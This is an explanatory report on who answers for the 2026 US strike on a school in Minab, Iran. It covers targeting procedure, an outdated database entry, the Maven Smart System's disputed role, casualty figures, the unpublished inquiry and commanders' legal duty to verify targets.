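# Accountability when automated military analysis misses critical information

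## How automated military analysis works and how it can miss something

Automated military analysis is the use of software to sort intelligence, propose targets or warn of threats before a person decides what to do. Armed forces have used such tools for decades. A growing share of them now use machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Accountability becomes a question when the analysis omits a fact that mattered. For example, a building on a target list might become a school without anyone who approves the attack learning of the change. People briefed on the preliminary US findings have given roughly that explanation for the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026.

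Commentators disagree about who should answer for an attack when automated analysis has missed a critical fact. Some hold the commander who ordered the attack responsible, others the state or the company that supplied the software, and some philosophers argue that no one can fairly be blamed. Each position depends on assumptions about how the fact was missed and who had a chance to catch it.

A miss is a failure to bring a relevant fact to the person making the decision, whether the fault lies in the software, the data or a human reviewer. A false alarm is the opposite error, a warning about something that is not there.

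### Decision support systems and autonomous weapons

A decision support system is software that gathers, analyses or ranks information for a person who then decides, and it does not itself release a weapon. An autonomous weapon, once someone has switched it on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare the two in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They write that decision support can describe a situation by filtering and flagging information, predict events such as enemy troop movements, or recommend an action. It is used in several stages of targeting, while autonomous weapons are used only in the stage when a force carries out the attack.

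An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can kill at once, whereas the same error in a decision support system does harm only if a person acts on it. In practice this distinction is less clear, as Blanchard and Bruun concede. People tend to rely on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants, which is known as automation bias, and an officer with this bias may end up passively approving whatever the software recommends.

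Decision support need not involve AI. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same inputs always produce the same answer, so an investigator can trace a wrong answer to a wrong input or formula. It is often hard to reconstruct how a system that has learned from data produced its output. The paper also objects to the word "support" because it assumes that the software helps the person using it.

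### The path of a fixed target

Public documents describe American targeting procedure in some detail, mainly the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) and *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which sets out targeting doctrine. Many pages of *Target Development Standards* are marked "for official use only." When it came to light, *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) drew attention to it and to its warning, in bold type, that careless target development can do strategic damage to the United States. The Joint Chiefs revise both documents every few years, so details may have changed.

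Satellites photograph a barracks in a hostile country, and other agencies may intercept its communications. An analyst then enters the barracks in the target database, the official record of places and objects from which the military develops strike targets. In 2016 this was the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) manages. For each subject, only an organisation with "responsible producer" status can create, change or delete the controlled records. An analyst elsewhere who notices that the barracks has closed must send that organisation a change request.

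If a military command wants the barracks as a possible target, its staff build an electronic folder describing the site's location, its function and the effect an attack would have on the enemy. Reviewers who did not build the folder check it against the standards. If it passes, the barracks becomes a candidate target.

The next step is target vetting, which checks before any strike that the intelligence behind the target is accurate and current. The command sends the folder to at least four agencies: the CIA, the DIA, the National Security Agency (which intercepts communications) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which handles imagery and maps). Each can concur, concur with comments, disagree or abstain. Each judges only what falls within its own discipline, so four concurrences do not mean that four agencies have independently checked the whole case. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's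 2016 standards allow ten working days for a routine reply and 48 hours for an urgent one, and treat about twenty targets as a manageable batch.

How much vetting a target must have is less settled than the procedure implies. The 2016 text states that the importance of vetting "cannot be overstated", yet lets commanders skip it at their own risk. Two years later, in the doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff called vetting optional and reserved it for targets that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterisation or that may serve both military and civilian purposes. They reasoned that vetting every target would strain the agencies and draw effort away from the hard cases. This is sensible, but a building that the database wrongly lists as an ordinary barracks could go unvetted because it does not look like a hard case. The doctrine also explicitly states that the agencies' replies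 do not restrict the commander's authority to strike or shift any of the risk to the agencies.

Validation follows vetting and is partly a legal review. A military lawyer advises whether an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, and a senior officer decides whether to add the barracks to the list of valid targets, with or without restrictions. Schools, hospitals and religious sites belong on a separate no-strike list. Everyone at this stage depends on the folder. If it describes a barracks but a different building now stands there, the lawyer's advice may be wrong even if it would be sound for a barracks.

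A target can stay listed for years, so keeping its entry current matters as much as the first check. The 2016 standards call for continual monitoring, but for new vetting only when someone has observed a significant change in what the site does. A change that nobody observes therefore doesn't prompt new vetting. As a safeguard, each command limits how old the supporting intelligence may be, and a target whose intelligence is older than that should come off the list until it has passed vetting and validation again. The standards set no common age limit, but they call for a review of the target lists attached to war plans at least every three years.

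When the command prepares an attack, planners match weapons to the barracks, estimate the likely harm to civilians and rank the target by priority. The folders are long, so staff condense each one into a brief. The commander approves the prioritised list, and orders go out to the units. Staff are supposed to confirm before the strike that the earlier decisions still hold.

The process described so far is deliberate targeting, in which the force knows of the target in advance. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during operations, usually within the current 24 hours, such as a missile launcher that leaves its shelter or a commander whose location has just become known. Staff find the target, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon, attack and assess the result. The same general standards apply, but under the doctrine, staff may know less about such a target before they strike.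 Haste is the obvious danger in dynamic targeting, while the danger with a planned target is more often that the information is out of date.

The two dangers occur together when a war opens with a large number of planned strikes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to Washington Post reporting cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Vetting 1,000 targets in batches of twenty would take fifty batches, or about two years of working days if the agencies handled them one after another. The agencies can work on several batches at once, and many of the targets had presumably been listed long before the war. But the checks on those targets would then be old too, and would be reliable only if someone had kept the records current.

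### What the Maven Smart System does

The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main AI-based decision support system for targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an attempt to search drone video by machine. Google, an early contractor, withdrew in 2018 under employee pressure, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*. Harper (2026) reported in September, in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, that a Pentagon official put the number of users at more than 100,000. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems for analysing data, according to Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*.

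Image recognition was the original function of these systems. Engineers train a model on pictures that people have labelled. The model then proposes labels for the objects in a new picture and gives each label a confidence score. The software typically shows the analyst only the objects that score above a set threshold, so the analyst doesn't see an object that scores below it. Lowering the threshold reduces these misses but produces more false alarms.

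The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Livingstone repeats. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Image models have changed a good deal since then, so these figures should not be used to judge the 2026 system. They also do not separate objects that Maven overlooked from objects it mislabelled. In a 2021 Air Force experiment, a targeting model was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, but its confidence score was 90%. An analyst who took that score at face value would have had no sign that the result needed checking. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, attributed the errors to the wrong training data.

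Maven's second function is data fusion, which merges radar signals, satellite and drone pictures, intercepted communications and other sources into one map-like display. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) summarises the remaining steps, as described by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, at a Palantir conference in March 2026. According to Stanley, Maven identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and generates courses of action, including the line of attack and the munitions. Commanders once used eight or nine systems for this, but can now go from identifying a target to ordering an attack in a single system. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, says Maven's tools can also help estimate collateral damage and assess strikes afterwards. It stresses that Maven is a platform that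 other companies' models plug into. The degree of automation varies from task to task.

A single display removes some of the gaps between separate systems. It also seems complete, although it can show only what its operators have connected to it.

Since late 2024 the platform has included a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to generate text. The model was Anthropic's Claude, and accounts of its role conflict. Defense One, drawing on the journalist Shashank Joshi, describes it as a sophisticated interface that helps the other modules work together and does not itself recommend targets. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by category, rank them by strategic importance, and draw up new lists from damage reports within minutes. Livingstone writes that Claude itself ranks the targets and drafts legal justifications for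 strikes. If the model only passes requests to older modules, a missing fact was most likely absent from the data or lost in those modules. If it ranks and summarises, it could also have left the fact out, and a reader cannot tell from a fluent summary what is missing. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic as a supplier, after the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has brought in other suppliers, including OpenAI.

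Such systems may make targeting faster without making it more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no sign that the first American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Civilian harm rose during that period, but this does not establish that the software caused the increase.

### The database underneath

Analysis of a fixed target starts from its database record, however capable the software is. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the planned replacement of MIDB in *Defense Intelligence* (2020). The report describes MIDB as more than 20 years old and unable to store all the information that forces needed. People had to update its records largely by hand, and it could not use machine learning. It did not contain publicly available information,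 such as a school's website. Hundreds of other military tools connected to it, so a wrong entry could spread widely. GAO did not count wrong records, so the report explains why entries would go stale but not how often they did.

The DIA began developing MIDB's replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), in 2018. MARS is meant to take in data automatically, track the movement of forces and draw on public sources. GAO found that the DIA had no comprehensive plan for consulting the commands and agencies that would depend on MARS, and that some of them did not know what happened to their suggestions. Officials also expected that some connected systems would need significant, possibly costly, modernisation before they could use the new data. In the meantime, MIDB would receive only limited maintenance.

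The timetable then slipped. In November 2023 the agency's director, Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, promised a first working version in spring 2024 and full capability in 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* later gave a target of early 2026, with MIDB to retire once MARS was complete. The war with Iran began in the same period.

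Berrier told AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, that open sources would enrich each record in MARS and that the number of records for each facility was "going up exponentially". With far more information, the database should be less likely to lack a decisive fact, but the people and programs searching it may be more likely to overlook one.

### Where a miss arises

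Misses differ by the stage at which the fact is lost. The Minab strike is a real example of a fact recorded in the wrong place. The Russian military television channel Zvezda, relaying a Bloomberg report in June 2026, said a Pentagon analyst had noted changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official database. The other examples in the table are invented.

| Where the fact drops out | Example | Who was best placed to catch it |
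|---|---|---|
| Never collected | Families move into a disused warehouse, and no satellite or informant picks it up. | Those who decide where to direct surveillance |
| Recorded in an unconnected system | An analyst notes changes at the Minab site in a tool with no link to the target database (Zvezda). | The analyst, and whoever left the two systems unlinked |
| Out of date | A barracks becomes a clinic, but its record keeps the old description. | The organisation that owns the record |
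| Not detected by a model | Cloud covers part of a refugee camp, and the image model labels nothing there. | Developers, testers and the unit that relies on the model |
| Ranked low or left out of a summary | An agency comments that a building has a new, separate entrance, and the brief omits the comment. | Whoever wrote the brief, or configured the software that did |
| Shown but not noticed | A playground is visible on the screen, and the officer checking the coordinates passes over it. | The reviewer, and those who set the reviewer's workload |

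The last case overlaps with what psychologists call an omission error, in which a person fails to notice or act on a problem because the automated aid did not flag it.

One strike can involve several of these failures. If a note stays in an unconnected tool, the official record goes out of date, and a vetting team that relies on the record may then confirm the mistake. Calling the whole chain "human error" or "AI error" settles very little. Failing to update the record is a human error, but software that could have compared the record with recent imagery, and did not, may also have contributed. An image model can also perform exactly as its makers promised and still not detect that a building's use has changed, because the roof looks the same.

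### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Writers on the subject often use these three words interchangeably, which causes some of their disagreements. Responsibility here means that a person can fairly be blamed for an outcome, given what that person did, knew and could have done. Military documents also use the word for an assigned duty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, for example, keep the command responsible for the quality of its target intelligence even when another organisation produces it. An officer can have such a duty and still deserve no blame for missing a fact that stayed hidden after the officer took every reasonable step.

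Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and face consequences for it. Both institutions and people can be accountable, even without proof of personal fault. For example, a ministry can owe an explanation for a strike before anyone knows which analyst, if any, made a mistake. Livingstone quotes Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former director of intelligence at US Central Command, as saying that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible". She was predicting who would face the consequences, which leaves open whether that commander would deserve them.

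Liability means facing those consequences under the law. An individual may be convicted of a crime, a state may have to make reparation, and a company may have to pay damages or a penalty under its contract. Each kind of liability has its own tests of fault and proof, so a court can acquit an officer of a crime while the state still owes compensation to the families.

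## The strike on the Minab school: what was recorded, what was missed and what is still unpublished

For about ten years, the US military's target database apparently described a school in the Iranian city of Minab as part of a naval base. American missiles destroyed the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. A US general submitted an investigation of the strike in April, but the Pentagon had not published it by late November. Satellite images, videos and lists of the dead are public, but almost everything the public knows about what happened inside the armed forces comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

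### How the building became a school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood on the same block as a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. The school building had once been part of the base. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg's September investigation concluded that the walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a summary in a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration. Exactly when lessons began at the school is unclear.

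The change was visible from above, and an analyst could have learned what the building was without secret sources. The New York Times found that watchtowers near the building were gone, three public entrances had been added, a sports field had been painted on the asphalt, and the walls had been painted blue and pink. Bloomberg found a football pitch, playground markings and rows for assembly in an image from 2018. Summarising CNN's reporting for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Yuan (2026) writes in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* that an image from December 2025, two months before the strike, apparently showed a crowd of people playing in the yard. Albergotti (2026) points out in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the school also had a website, and that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

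The school had ties to the base. More than 30 Iranian schools share its name and serve families close to the Guard or other state institutions, according to the Associated Press, in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Some pupils were children of officers at the base, and others came from local families. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war, told Congress in May that the school was "located on an active IRGC cruise missile base" and that the case was therefore more complex than the average strike, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. The Associated Press partly supports his account, since it also places the school inside the same walled compound as the base. The shared outer wall may help explain how an analyst first took the whole block for a single site, but it does not explain why that description remained for years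 after the fence went up.

### The 2019 note and the reviews that followed

An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in an unconnected tool. The note never reached commanders, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, and at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the one the military uses to develop its targets. This is the clearest miss in the case, because the government had the decisive fact but stored it where the people building the target would not find it.

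Accounts differ on what the analyst wrote and who read it. The Los Angeles Times account mentions changes at the site. A US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school, but that this was "not sufficiently made known" across staffs and agencies, and that target developers did not know of it. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dated 24 July, Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, wrote that the analyst had raised concerns about the site and that the Pentagon's report should explain why they "were ignored" (Kaine, 2026).

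The analyst's concern was ignored only if someone working on the target saw the note. If no one did, most of the fault lies with whoever left the tools unconnected, though the analyst may share it if they didn't also send a change request to the organisation that owned the database record. If someone read the note and dismissed it, that person bears much more responsibility. The official's account to the Associated Press suggests that no one working on the target saw the note, but it comes from one unnamed person.

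Reviewers looked at the site several more times over the following years without correcting the database, and the site kept its status as a valid military target. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. If Bloomberg dated its image correctly, the playground markings had been visible for at least a year by then, so the usual explanation of "outdated imagery" may be too generous. The public evidence does not show whether reviewers opened a 2019 picture and failed to notice the school, or confirmed the out-of-date entry without opening a picture.

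Few people may have been looking closely. The New York Times reported that Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its first years, said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

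### Warnings before the war

The databases contained warnings that the Iranian records were old. CNN reported on 7 July, citing three unnamed sources, that senior officers had received messages saying the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Two of the sources said commanders bypassed the warnings out of "expediency", according to a summary by the progressive news site Common Dreams. According to Yuan, the warnings appeared in both the old target database, MIDB, and its unfinished replacement, MARS. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* places them inside the platform that staff use to develop targets, where they would have been hard to overlook.

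CNN's sources blamed Pentagon leaders for pressing officers to supply targets quickly in the last stage before the war and for weeks afterwards. Staff had time to update only some of the records, so they began with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that posed the most direct threat to American forces. Many lower-priority records were still out of date when the war began. Some, including the school's, relied on intelligence about ten years old.

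Updating the information on launchers first was reasonable if there was no time to update everything, but the United States chose when the war would start. Twenty-five senators made this point in a July letter to Hegseth and Cooper, noting that the administration had spent weeks planning the attack. Commanders could also have left sites with outdated information off the first day's list and struck them later. Nothing in the public record suggests that a naval compound in Minab had to be hit that morning.

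If CNN's account is right, the databases issued an accurate warning and people overrode it, so this failure was not a miss by the software. The warning covered many targets and did not show that this one had become a school. The commanders who set it aside therefore accepted an unknown number of wrong records without knowing what any of the errors were. That is a different kind of fault from approving an attack on a known school, and more serious than trusting a record that carried no warning.

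Central Command reviewed its targets before the operation, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone asked the intelligence agencies to vet them. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this step for strikes on the opening day of a campaign. The official was judging what commanders normally do, which doesn't show what they did here. The agencies share responsibility for confirming a false description if they vetted the site and concurred, but if the command skipped vetting, the commander bore the risk.

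Later checks could also have caught the mistake. According to The New York Times, officers are supposed to verify a target against imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency when DIA data is old. The newspaper reported in March that investigators were examining that agency's work too. Military experts told Albergotti that reviewers would normally look at a planned target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and, if something seemed odd, could ask for image-recognition software to compare new pictures with old ones. The experts did not know whether anyone had asked for such a comparison at Minab. This procedure is weak because the software is used only if a reviewer already suspects a change.

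### The morning of 28 February

The strike happened on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began hitting Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and the school's staff telephoned parents to collect their children. State media announced at 10:15 that schools across the country would close, the Associated Press reports. Many families had not yet arrived when the first missile hit, at about 11:16 or 11:20, according to accounts that the monitoring group Airwars (2026) collected. A second missile followed. A Red Crescent doctor said staff had moved some pupils into the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit the room too. Only a few of those children survived.

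Airwars counts at least two missiles, while a spokesman for Iran's education ministry said there were three. The Associated Press could not establish how many hit the school, but its analysis of satellite images shows damage to at least five buildings in the compound. American forces struck the base again within about two hours.

The physical evidence points to the United States. The open-source investigators at Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school. Bellingcat and others also identified fragments displayed by Iranian state media as parts of a Tomahawk. ProPublica notes that the United States is the only party to the war known to have that missile.

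The missiles seem to have hit the building they were aimed at. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that the DIA's "target coding" labelled the school building itself as a military target when the agency passed the data to Central Command, whose officers then produced the coordinates. If so, the officers were wrong about what the building was, and more accurate missiles would not have prevented the strike on the school.

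According to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Minab was one of more than 1,000 targets on the first day, and the total reached 13,000 after a month. That pace left little time for last-minute review, though planners had weeks to check the fixed sites on the first day's list.

### How many people died

The reported tolls range from 156 to about 180. Iranian state media soon settled on 168 dead. On 9 April the prosecutor of Minab County lowered this to 156 after identifying victims, many of them by DNA. Airwars has confirmed 157 deaths by name and puts the possible total at up to 168. Higher figures come from March, when Iranian officials told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died. Human Rights Watch (2026) repeated that number after matching some of the names on published lists with body bags and caskets. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due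 to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, CNN) cited state media for 168 children and 14 teachers, a total of 182.

| Deaths | Who gives the figure | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|
| 156 | Prosecutor of Minab County, April | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child |
| 157 to 168 | Airwars, October | At least 123 children and 34 adults, all identified by name |
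| 168 | Iranian state media | All the dead |
| At least 175 | Iranian officials, March | All the dead, "most of them children" |
| 182 | State media, as Cohen and colleagues report | 168 children and 14 teachers |

The figure of 182 probably arose when someone mistook the early total of 168 for the number of children and added the teachers. The most careful counts are those of the prosecutor and Airwars. The two counts are nearly equal but not fully independent, because Airwars checked the prosecutor's list against other sources when compiling its own. Politics has affected how both sides have handled the deaths. Iran shut down the internet on the day of the strike, kept most foreign journalists out and used the number 168 in its propaganda, while members of the US Congress still quote 175.

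### The cuts to civilian protection

In Bloomberg's September investigation, officials involved in the unpublished review said that staff cuts and an overreliance on AI had contributed, along with the old intelligence. Under orders from Hegseth, the Pentagon had dismantled most of the units that work to reduce civilian harm and cut their staff by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people across the department. The team at Central Command went from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike, according to Erfan's summary.

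Wes Bryant, a former employee of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the office's work on updating the no-strike lists. The Pentagon set up the office at the direction of Congress, and Bryant, who joined in 2024, led its work on assessing civilian harm. A second former official, speaking anonymously, called the bombing a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

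The staff cuts removed people who might have caught the error, though how much difference they would have made at Minab is uncertain. The database was wrong well before the cuts, the analyst's note was written three years before Congress ordered the centre's creation, and Bryant himself said that colleagues knew the no-strike list was out of date while he worked there. The centre had evidently not found the school in its first two years. But updating the list was the task most likely to reveal the school, and the cuts ended that work shortly before a war in which the list would matter. A team of ten at Central Command could not have examined 1,000 targets in detail, but it could have searched the fixed sites for schools, starting with those whose records carried warnings.

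### Human error or reliance on AI

Investigators considered whether AI models or other data-processing programs had caused the mistake. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the reason, and that they thought the mistake was a common human error in wartime. A week later, Albergotti reached the same conclusion from interviews with former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said that the site was a fixed target on a list built up over decades, whereas the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argued that AI might have prevented the strike by comparing satellite images or finding the school with an internet search.

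Bloomberg's account six months later seems to contradict this. Staff had far less time to finalise targets than in earlier conflicts, and with the Maven Smart System they assembled and vetted target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag the old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Palantir denies that its software was at fault.

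The March and September reports mostly don't contradict each other, because the March reports were about the origin of the error and the September report was about the failure to catch it. People created the database entry and left it unchanged, probably before Maven was in wide use. In the last weeks before the strike, staff may have trusted the software to find errors in the records they gave it. Investigators had also learned more by September. The formal inquiry opened in March with a plan to interview everyone involved, from planners to the crews who carried out the strike, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). If staff described what they expected of Maven, they probably did so in those interviews.

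The September account still does not establish that Maven malfunctioned. If Maven was set up to compare the record with recent imagery and missed the playground, the failure was one of detection. But no public evidence shows that anyone had set it up to make this comparison in February. If no one had, the staff were relying on a check that did not exist, and the fault lies in their training or in what they were told the system could do. It is also unclear whether Maven displayed the warnings in MIDB and MARS, or whether it could search the tool that held the 2019 note.

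Some accounts give AI a larger role, but on weaker evidence. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Klare cites a preliminary Central Command assessment for the claim that the school was on an AI-generated target list, but describes AI's part in the strike as unclear. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets. Even if a model selected the Minab school for the first day's list, it would have chosen from existing records that described the building as military. The headline of Erfan's article says the Pentagon "blames AI", but the article itself presents AI as one cause among several.

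The officials in both sets of reports had reasons to favour particular explanations. Central Command can blame the DIA's data, the DIA can blame commanders for not checking it, and officers who used Maven may prefer to blame the software rather than their own haste. Because the officials are anonymous, we cannot tell which of these groups they came from. The old database entry is the best-supported part of the story, because several news organisations confirmed it separately and the satellite images are consistent with it. The Washington Post (2026), for example, had its own sources for a probable intelligence error on the target list. Only Bloomberg reported the claim about what staff expected of Maven.

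### The inquiry

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the military had probably hit the school, according to Bloomberg. In July, CNN's Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that analysts had completed the first two stages of the battle damage assessment, the standard review of what a strike hit, within a week, and that these indicated American responsibility. President Trump nevertheless told reporters on 7 March that Iran had hit the school. The preliminary finding that the United States was responsible became public on 11 March. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) and several other outlets confirmed it independently through officials.

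Central Command gave the inquiry to a general from outside the command, whom it has not named. The general submitted a report in April. On 19 May Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, replied that the United States had still not taken responsibility after 80 days, although in past cases the Pentagon had done so before an investigation ended. The Pentagon admitted its mistake less than a month after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

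The third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July. Cohen's sources called its omission unprecedented for a strike of this importance. One linked it to events the year before, when a DIA assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted Trump's account of their success and the agency's director later lost his post. A US official instead told CNN that the outside investigation was meant to replace the third stage, because the agencies involved in the strike should not investigate it. The official had a point, since the DIA would have been reviewing a target that its own data had mislabelled. But Central Command restricted the interview records to a handful of officers, so commanders still bombing Iran could not learn from them.

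Democrats in Congress had been asking for answers since March, when more than 120 of them wrote to Hegseth about AI and the strike. In *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported a public demand for the findings on 13 July. The letter from the 25 senators, which Senator Adam Schiff's office published in *Schiff Joins Slotkin, Gillibrand, & Colleagues to Press Pentagon to Release Findings* (2026), asked for the complete report, an unclassified version for the public, a plan to keep it from happening again and a briefing, all by 20 July. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, also said that Congress had not received enough information.

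Kaine followed with a letter on 24 July that contained seven questions and a deadline of 14 August. In four of them he asked when the Pentagon would release the report, what stage of review it had reached, who still had to sign it and what criteria they were using to judge it. In the other three he asked how an analyst formally reports a concern about a target, how the military reviews the target after that, and why the school stayed on the list for years. The answers would show whether the analyst in 2019 had a working procedure and did not use it, or had no effective way to get the record changed.

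The administration's public position shifted during these months, but it did not admit responsibility. Trump said in June that "mistakes are made", and later that month that he did not think the United States was responsible. In July he doubted that "there can be a conclusive report". Hegseth promised to release the findings when the time was right. In September, with those findings still unpublished, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The State Department rejected that conclusion.

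On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections (cited in Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). The report had been almost finished for months. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike.

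## The view that commanders answer for the attack, whatever the software missed

Many soldiers and lawyers hold that the commander who orders an attack answers for it, even if software failed to show that the target was a school. International law firmly supports this view because it requires the people who plan and order an attack to verify the target. But convicting them of a crime is much harder if they sincerely believed an incorrect record.

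### Why relying on software is no defence

A program cannot owe a legal duty or stand trial. The commander decides whether to use it, how far to trust it and when to order another check. If relying on software were a defence, a commander who checked very little would be legally safer than one who checked carefully and still got it wrong. Officers have long depended on maps, scouts and other people's reports without giving up responsibility for the attack. American targeting doctrine likewise leaves the risk with the commander even after the intelligence agencies have concurred.

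US Central Command has said that humans make the final decision on what to strike. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led that command, said in October 2026 that he believed a person had made the final call at Minab, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Jack Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, went further and said he saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike from March 2026, concludes that armed forces cannot delegate legal responsibility for verification to an algorithm. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, a 2022 article on autonomous weapons, also relies on the commander being ultimately responsible for authorising their use lawfully.

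Knowing that a human made the final decision does not settle whether that person was at fault. Central Command can use its statement to reassure people about AI without accepting blame for any particular strike. The person deciding may also have had little time and little more than a list to look at. EconoTimes, summarising Bloomberg's investigation, reports that Maven included the school site among its recommended targets for the first day and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Under Shanahan's view, this misplaced trust would be part of the command's own failure, because the command decides how its staff use the system.

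However, "the commander" is rarely one person. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, cites commentators who point out that a very senior commander may be able to take precautions that a junior one has no authority to take, so the duty to gather information can extend to the top of the chain of command. The people who set the date of the war could have postponed it for a week while analysts updated old records, but an officer turning a database entry into coordinates could not.

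### What attackers must do to verify a target

The central rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians. Those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, and refrain from an attack if they expect it to cause excessive civilian harm.

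The United States never ratified the protocol, but these duties bind it as customary international law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as law whether or not they have signed a treaty. Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, notes that the United States does not dispute this for the rule on precautions. The disagreement is about how much that rule requires.

"Feasible" limits the duty to what is practicable at the time. A platoon under fire can check far less than a headquarters choosing fixed targets weeks ahead. Just Security argues that attackers need, at a minimum, reasonably current data. American forces could observe the Minab site freely, and unclassified satellite images showed what the building had become, so relying on years-old data is hard to reconcile with doing everything feasible. CNN's later report that the databases contained warnings strengthens this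 argument, because leaving an unchecked site off the first day's list was also feasible.

The Pentagon interprets the duty more leniently. Under its Law of War Manual, as Kumar describes it, people using force should show due regard or diligence and judge in good faith on the information available at the time. Poor military judgment, including a mistake that kills civilians, is not by itself a breach. Australia, Côte d'Ivoire, the Netherlands and France interpret the duty as requiring accurate intelligence about protected buildings and civilian movements before an attack. The American interpretation lets an officer point to the database entry as the information available, whereas attacking without current intelligence may itself be a breach under the other four countries' interpretation.

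The presumption of civilian status should help in doubtful cases. Under Article 52(3) of the protocol, attackers who doubt whether a normally civilian building, such as a school, is in military use must presume that it is not. This presumption is less firmly established as customary law than Article 57, but in 2023 the Pentagon added a similar duty to its manual, under which people and objects count as protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

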